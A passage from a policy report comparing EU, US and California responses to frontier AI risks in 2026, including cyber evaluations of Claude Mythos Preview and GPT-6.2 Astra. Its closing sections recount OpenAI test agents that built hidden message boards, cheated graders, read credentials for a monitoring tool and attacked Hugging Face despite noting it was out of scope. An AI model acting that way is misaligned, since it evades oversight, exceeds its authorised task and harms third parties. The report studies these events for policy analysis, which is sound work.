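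Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of text fragments it learns from, then by six. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion fragments, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights that learned from 10 trillion fragments would need 2.4 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros. Anthropic now spends about that much on computing every day.

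A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

Computing is a crude measure of danger. As it gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will cross the threshold. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one and get much of its ability with far less computing. Lawmakers foresaw at least part of this problem, so they required the Commission to adjust the threshold when the technology changes and allowed it to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

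A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that it should designate. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duties began.

### What the makers must do

Every maker of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model poses systemic risk, the maker must also test it, including by attacking it, and reduce any risks found. The maker must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from theft.

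These extra duties apply even to models that anyone can download for free. But a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a maker's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so the original maker has to anticipate such changes before release.

The Act is least clear about models that a company has not released. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Act's duties cover risks from a model's development, and the Commission also counts a model as on the market if its maker uses it internally to provide a service to customers. A model that a company used only for its own research might fall outside the Act, much as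 Merrell's free thalidomide tablets fell outside the American drug law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers are already arguing over whether the exemption covers the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into outside organisations during tests.

The Act also does not define what counts as an adequate test. Independent experts answered that question in the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company documents how it will manage large-scale risks, sends the AI Office a report on each new frontier model, and reports serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

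Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta's head of global affairs said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing.

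### What the Commission can demand, order and fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The Commission can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or have independent experts test it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before giving an order, it can negotiate with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The Commission adopted the detailed procedure for these tests on 20 July 2026 (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026), less than two weeks before its powers began.

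The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $390 million, as much as the company spent every four days that year. A fast-growing company could treat such a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing the European market would be much harder to absorb.

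The Commission still has a harder task than Frances Kelsey, who could refuse thalidomide because Merrell's evidence was poor. To order new safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The regulator therefore bears much of the burden of proof, though less than under the Kehoe rule, because a company that withholds its test results breaks the law.

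### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission also asked makers of the riskiest models about their additional duties.

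In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's account of a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked both companies for more information, including whether new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

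By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered anyone to change or withdraw a model. Four months is not long for such an investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first case within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. It issued its first fine in December 2025, €120 million against Musk's social network X. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028, when the model involved would probably be obsolete.

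The Commission could act faster by ordering a fix instead of building a case for a fine. In November, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use all the available powers. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. That would take more staff, and the Commission has asked for 38 more for the AI Office.

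American pressure is another reason for caution. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A tariff would hurt European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, so officials might hesitate to impose a fine even if they could easily defend it in court.

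### The postponed rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules six days before the first of them were due to apply. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the rules for uses such as hiring, exams and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission had argued that businesses could not comply in time because the technical standards did not exist and many countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. It said that going ahead anyway would raise costs and slow innovation. These gaps did create a practical problem. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications has to show that its product is accurate enough, but without a standard it can only guess what an inspector will accept. By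 March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The Commission was responsible for some of the delay. It was due to give companies guidance on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026 but missed that deadline, its second, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. If a regulator can postpone a law because it has not prepared, companies have a reason to hope it prepares slowly.

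Critics saw a retreat under pressure from industry and Washington. Digital-rights groups called the wider package, which would also loosen privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In 2025 forty large businesses had petitioned the Commission to "stop the clock", and the American government had criticised the code of practice. Europeans who might lose a job or a loan because of a faulty program will wait at least sixteen months longer for the protection lawmakers had promised.

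The amendment only partly supports that explanation. OpenAI, Google and the Trump administration had most to gain from weakening the rules for frontier models, but lawmakers left the start date for those rules unchanged. They even widened the AI Office's authority to cover some products that companies build on their own models, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The amendment mainly helped the many ordinary businesses that make or use high-risk systems, so pressure from European industry is a better explanation than pressure from Silicon Valley. The Commission had wanted the new start dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers set fixed dates, which makes another delay harder.

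### Did the law catch up?

People who think law cannot keep up with AI can point to the Act's history. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5 and later models between the Act's proposal and the first day of enforcement. The Act's drafters did not anticipate the technology that now matters most, and when Anthropic built a model that could break into well-defended computers, the Commission could only ask for access to it.

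But about a year after ChatGPT came out, lawmakers agreed to add rules for that technology. They also avoided the mistake that Congress made with its ozone penalties in 1990. The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold without a new law, and experts can rewrite the code of practice as testing improves. When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, the rules already covered cyberattacks and loss of control.

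This more hopeful view is right about the text of the law but too optimistic about what followed. About 45 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the Commission's first formal requests. Lawmakers agreed on the rules in the first 12, and formal adoption, preparation and grace periods took up the other 33 or so. Such delays are normal in the EU, which gave companies two years to prepare for its privacy law. They therefore don't show that AI companies obtained extra time, though they do suit companies that release a new model every few months.

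Lawmakers were also lucky that the bill was still open when ChatGPT appeared. If they had passed it in the summer of 2022, they would have needed another law, though that law might not have taken years. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months, but it gave businesses something they wanted. A law that imposed new duties on them would have met more resistance. The flexible parts of the Act have had little testing so far. The Commission has not moved the threshold, and the scientific panel had barely begun to meet when enforcement started.

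How late the Act was depends on when the danger began. One possible starting point is the release of ChatGPT, which brought general-purpose models to the public but could not have caused large-scale harm in the sense used here. A stricter one is May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. The dates below give the lag from each starting point. The formal requests of August 2026 count as the first enforcement because a company can be fined for ignoring one. If only a penalty counts, the lag to enforcement is still growing.

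| Stage | Date | Lag from ChatGPT (November 2022) | Lag from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority knew: lawmakers agreed on rules for the riskiest models | December 2023 | 1 year | None (1 year 5 months before) |
| A binding rule applied: makers' duties began | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 2 months |
| First enforced: the Commission sent formal requests | August 2026 | 3 years 9 months | 1 year 3 months |

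## Claude Mythos Preview and the US federal response

The United States adopted a federal reporting requirement for frontier AI before the European Union did, but later dropped it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress and a successor can cancel. The order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems and required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and Congress did not replace it. When Anthropic trained a model that could outdo nearly all human hackers, no federal rule required the company to disclose it.

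### A model its maker would not sell

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Developers had fixed both by the time Anthropic described them.

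Anthropic offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It pledged up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Anthropic expected attackers to get a similar model before long and wanted defenders to repair their systems first.

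This was a large act of restraint that no official had ordered. It also let a private company decide who could repair their software first. A bank or hospital outside the programme had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the products it used. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards against hacking. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both helped test those safeguards before the launch.

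### How much of the leap was real

Anthropic had an obvious reason to overstate its model's abilities, and sceptics said it was doing so. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on many hacking tests and had been released without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claims against all the public evidence its researchers could find.

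The review separated finding a flaw from exploiting it to break in. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The lead could plausibly have been anywhere from three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the older tests were too easy to tell the two models apart.

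A regulator planning from the trend would have expected this level of ability around November 2026. It arrived in April, when the federal government had not yet settled on even a voluntary process for examining such models.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were searching much harder, some with free credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. The security company AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

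Reports from users also differed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

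The sceptics were therefore partly right, but this is not very reassuring. If older models could already find most of the flaws, some of the danger existed before April, and keeping Mythos Preview off the market did nothing to reduce it. Attackers had lacked a cheap way to exploit the flaws, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in capability there. It expected wide access to such models to force everyone to repair software much faster.

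### Eight months of test results

The AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to take over the smaller of the two networks below.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Type of network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with no weakness planted for the model to find |
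| Most successful model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Full takeovers | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the smaller network. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next-best model completed 16, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say how it would do against a well-protected company.

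They then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Success was also getting cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while its successor needed 15.4 hours and $168. The successor's fastest run cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

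Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI's safeguards were off in these tests, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not mean that a customer could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. The safeguards matter less if someone steals the model or if OpenAI runs it without them.

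The institute thought the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the higher of its two warning levels for hacking. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release GPT-6.2 Astra, and it did so publicly in November with that rating and with safeguards in place.

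### The order of 2 June

The federal government began with voluntary agreements. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre announced that several leading developers would let it examine models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The White House was also preparing an executive order and had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it later that month.

Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order on 21 May. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a version that Lennett calls nearly identical (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

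According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order cut the maximum to 30. The cut suggests that the industry had some influence, but EY reports that White House officials had also worried about the draft's effect on innovation.

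The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* imposes requirements only on government agencies. They had 60 days to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access, and choose with officials which outsiders should get the model first.

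The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with those outsiders, whom the order calls "trusted partners", not when it releases the model publicly. Officials would therefore see a model earlier than the figure suggests. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so under this arrangement the government could have had it well before then.

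Thirty days is enough time to run a test like Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra usually finished in less than a day, but far too little to build one. The arrangement therefore depends on the government having hard enough tests ready before each model arrives. The UK institute is probably the best in the world at building such tests, yet one that took it five months to build was beaten on the first attempt.

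Much of the rest of the order is about defence. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their own systems and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs with industry. The Department of Homeland Security had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are close to the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, and they would be useful whatever the companies released next. The Attorney General also had to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI, but hacking was already a crime, and prosecutors can act only once someone has attempted it.

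The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to create a licence, though Congress could still create one.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had released to fewer customers. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or show to foreigners.

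The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to every company. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

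The likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

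The US Commerce Secretary can therefore stop a frontier model. But Congress wrote the export law to control what leaves the country, so it contains no safety test, and a company cannot know in advance what would satisfy the department. The power is also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 under the directive's terms. That person would have lost access only because Anthropic could not comply without switching the model off for everyone.

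### The framework nobody could read

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. The administration shared its review framework with the largest AI companies but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking for its release. The groups included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

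The groups accepted that some details should stay secret. Publishing a hacking test would let developers train for it and might help attackers. But the groups saw no such reason to hide the framework's standards, requirements or operation. They also warned that sharing it only with the biggest companies could put smaller developers at a disadvantage and lead to regulatory capture. Large developers can help shape the standard, and small ones cannot prepare a model for review without knowing what officials look for.

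Secrecy also makes the arrangement hard to judge. If a company hands over a model for two days instead of 30, or releases it after officials have objected, the public may not find out. As the groups pointed out, Congress has the same problem when deciding whether to turn the framework into law. In 1998 the CFTC at least asked its questions about derivatives in public, so anyone could later see which warnings other officials had ignored.

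### The "morally binding" accord

Over the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents carried out break-ins, including one at the AI company Hugging Face. The administration responded with an accord, which Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models.

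The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The layers include a company's own monitoring of its models, audits by outsiders and oversight by an independent board, as *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) both describe it as voluntary. Unlike a constitution, it cannot be enforced in court.

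The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Both could find support for their view in the text, which mentions the possibility of future laws or regulations.

The promise of outside audits could still be valuable, because a company that made it in front of the President will find it awkward to refuse an audit. But METR's experience at Anthropic shows that an audit's value depends heavily on what the auditors may see and publish, and a one-page document has little room to specify that.

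| Federal step in 2026 | Who has to do what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 5 May | Companies volunteer models for testing | Only the company |
| Executive order, 2 June | Agencies must build tests and improve defences; companies may take part | Only the company |
| Export directive, 12 to 30 June | Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals | The Commerce Department |
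| Accord, 29 September | Six companies promise controls and audits, with no legal penalty | Only the company |

### The case for voluntary rules

The administration thinks that binding rules would endanger America's lead in AI. Its order of 2 June rejected "overly burdensome regulation", and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), treats American leadership and better cyber defence as parts of one policy. This view has merit because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. If a regulator holds a model back for six months, hospitals and power companies go without its help, and a foreign rival may use the time to build a similar model. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead.

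Voluntary arrangements are also quick. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while the EU made its first formal requests 45 months after ChatGPT's release. Project Glasswing took no government time. A supporter of the administration could fairly say that Anthropic chose to keep the country's most dangerous hacking model off the market in the spring of 2026, and that no law would have worked faster.

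Critics reply that this depended on which company developed these abilities first. Anthropic predicted in April that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who cared less about safety. A voluntary system cannot make a company take part, and one that declines gains an advantage over those that wait. Companies that do take part still decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough.

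Protecting the lead over China is also a weaker argument against the rules under discussion than against regulation in general. The administration has already accepted that officials may spend 30 days with a model before its maker shares it. Making those 30 days compulsory would change almost nothing for companies that already take part. The added burden would fall on companies that now refuse, which are the ones the rule is meant to reach. A power to block releases would be a bigger step, because a cautious agency could use it to hold back a good model for months, as the FDA sometimes did with drugs.

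The June directive also weakens the administration's case, even for someone who cares only about innovation. Without a law on unsafe models, officials alarmed about Fable 5 used the export law, gave few reasons and shut down a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Just Security warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may have no choice but to keep issuing private orders of this kind. Companies could plan more easily around a published standard, a deadline for the regulator's decision and a right of appeal. Anthropic made the same point in its statement, supporting a power to block unsafe models as long as the process was transparent and fair.

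### What Congress could add

The House bill would establish the federal testing centre in law, making it harder for a president to close. Companies could still refuse to hand over their models unless Congress also made testing compulsory.

Since the November elections, some members of Congress have proposed requiring companies to report safety incidents. Officials would learn of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face because the law required companies to report it, and they could fine a company that didn't, but the requirement would not let them prevent the next break-in.

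The power of the proposed independent checks before release would depend on what happens when a model does badly. If the company only has to publish the result, the checkers would have about as much power as the UK institute. If the company can't release the model until a regulator accepts the result, the United States would require approval before sale for frontier AI, which is more than the EU requires.

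Any of these bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects should then improve, because the Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees that decide which bills get a hearing. But Trump can veto any bill they pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. A duty to report incidents probably has the best chance, since the companies have already promised audits and the accord allows for legislation. A power to block releases has the worst chance, because Trump's own order explicitly does not authorise one.

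Even a successful bill would take time to have any effect. If Trump signed one in June 2027 and it gave companies a year to prepare, as the EU's law did, its duties would begin 26 months after the Mythos Preview announcement. By comparison, the models took less than eight months to progress from a weakly defended network to a hardened one.

### The dates

The dates below start with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, although the company had already been using the model internally for at least several weeks, and Epoch AI's findings suggest that older models already posed some of the danger. US officials knew about the model before the public did, because Anthropic was discussing it with them, so the delay was not due to their being unaware of it. This report does not count the June directive as a binding rule because it applied to one company and lasted 18 days. If it did, both the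 rule and its enforcement would date to June 2026, two months after the announcement.

| Stage | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – |
| An authority knew: Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials | By April 2026 | None |
| A binding federal rule applied | Not by early December 2026 | Almost 8 months and growing |
| First enforced | Not by early December 2026 | Almost 8 months and growing |

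## OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face and California's AI law

California has had a binding law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI since January 2026, while Congress has not passed one. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. No human had told them to. State officials concluded that the breach did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. Two years earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that might have covered it.

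### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the stricter bill, SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

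Before they began training a model, developers would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or used one internally except for training and "reasonable evaluation".

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If the computing had cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

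OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, which was unusual for a state bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill because its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence of what models could do.

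His point about size was reasonable, and it also applies to the EU's computing threshold. In his point about risky settings, he assumed that the danger comes from customers using a model, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act was based on the same assumption. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers.

### What California passed instead

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the law's main requirements. An AI company with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. It must also report the most serious incidents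 to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require annual audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it doesn't ban the release of unsafe models. A company must follow the plan it publishes, but the state doesn't judge whether the plan is good enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, was spending that much on research and development every 15 minutes in early 2026.

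New York and Illinois have followed with frontier AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident but does not take effect until January 2027.

### From a message in May to a breach in July

OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach, gives the fullest public account of it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same size that OpenAI was preparing to sell, also took part. The company was running many copies of each model as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. It meant to keep most of the agents separate from one another and off the internet.

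| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages there and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
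| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, links it to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

The alarm of 27 June was the clearest missed chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move around the company's network. The people on call decided they did not need to stop the test. When the shared store crashed a week later, OpenAI's security team fixed the faults it found and wiped the message board without understanding what it was. The managers in charge did not know what colleagues had seen in May. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

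The test was a set of 898 hacking exercises, each requiring a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on those exercises looked for answers elsewhere. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

Most of these agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read on the internet that a grader would also check how they found it, so they continued attacking Hugging Face for days in search of the intended solution. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents wrote in their working notes that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task, but attacked it anyway.

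About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a legal analysis by the research institute LawAI. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm in June. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

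Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four such incidents.

### A fault in the model or in the company?

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the breach titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel said that no human directed the individual steps. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, but concluded that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents was no assurance that people could control more capable ones.

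*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic security. The other, which the panel thought was more serious, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. OpenAI's investigation partly supports the second explanation. During training, agents had sometimes received high scores for cheating, which makes a model more likely to cheat again.

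Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical problem and neglected corporate liability, an established remedy. The warnings of May and June are good evidence for this view. If a chemical plant leaked after the company running it ignored two alarms, most people would first ask why the company ignored them.

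Better security would not remove the tendency to cheat, but it would reduce the damage. A rule requiring companies to contain models during tests, and to stop a test if a model gets out, would therefore be useful whichever explanation is right.

### Why SB 53 did not cover it

California's law does apply to some internal use. A large developer's published plan has to cover it, and the company must send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The problem was the definition of a "critical safety incident", the only kind that a company has to report. LawAI sets out its four categories:

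| Category | When a company must report it |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | If it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death or injury |
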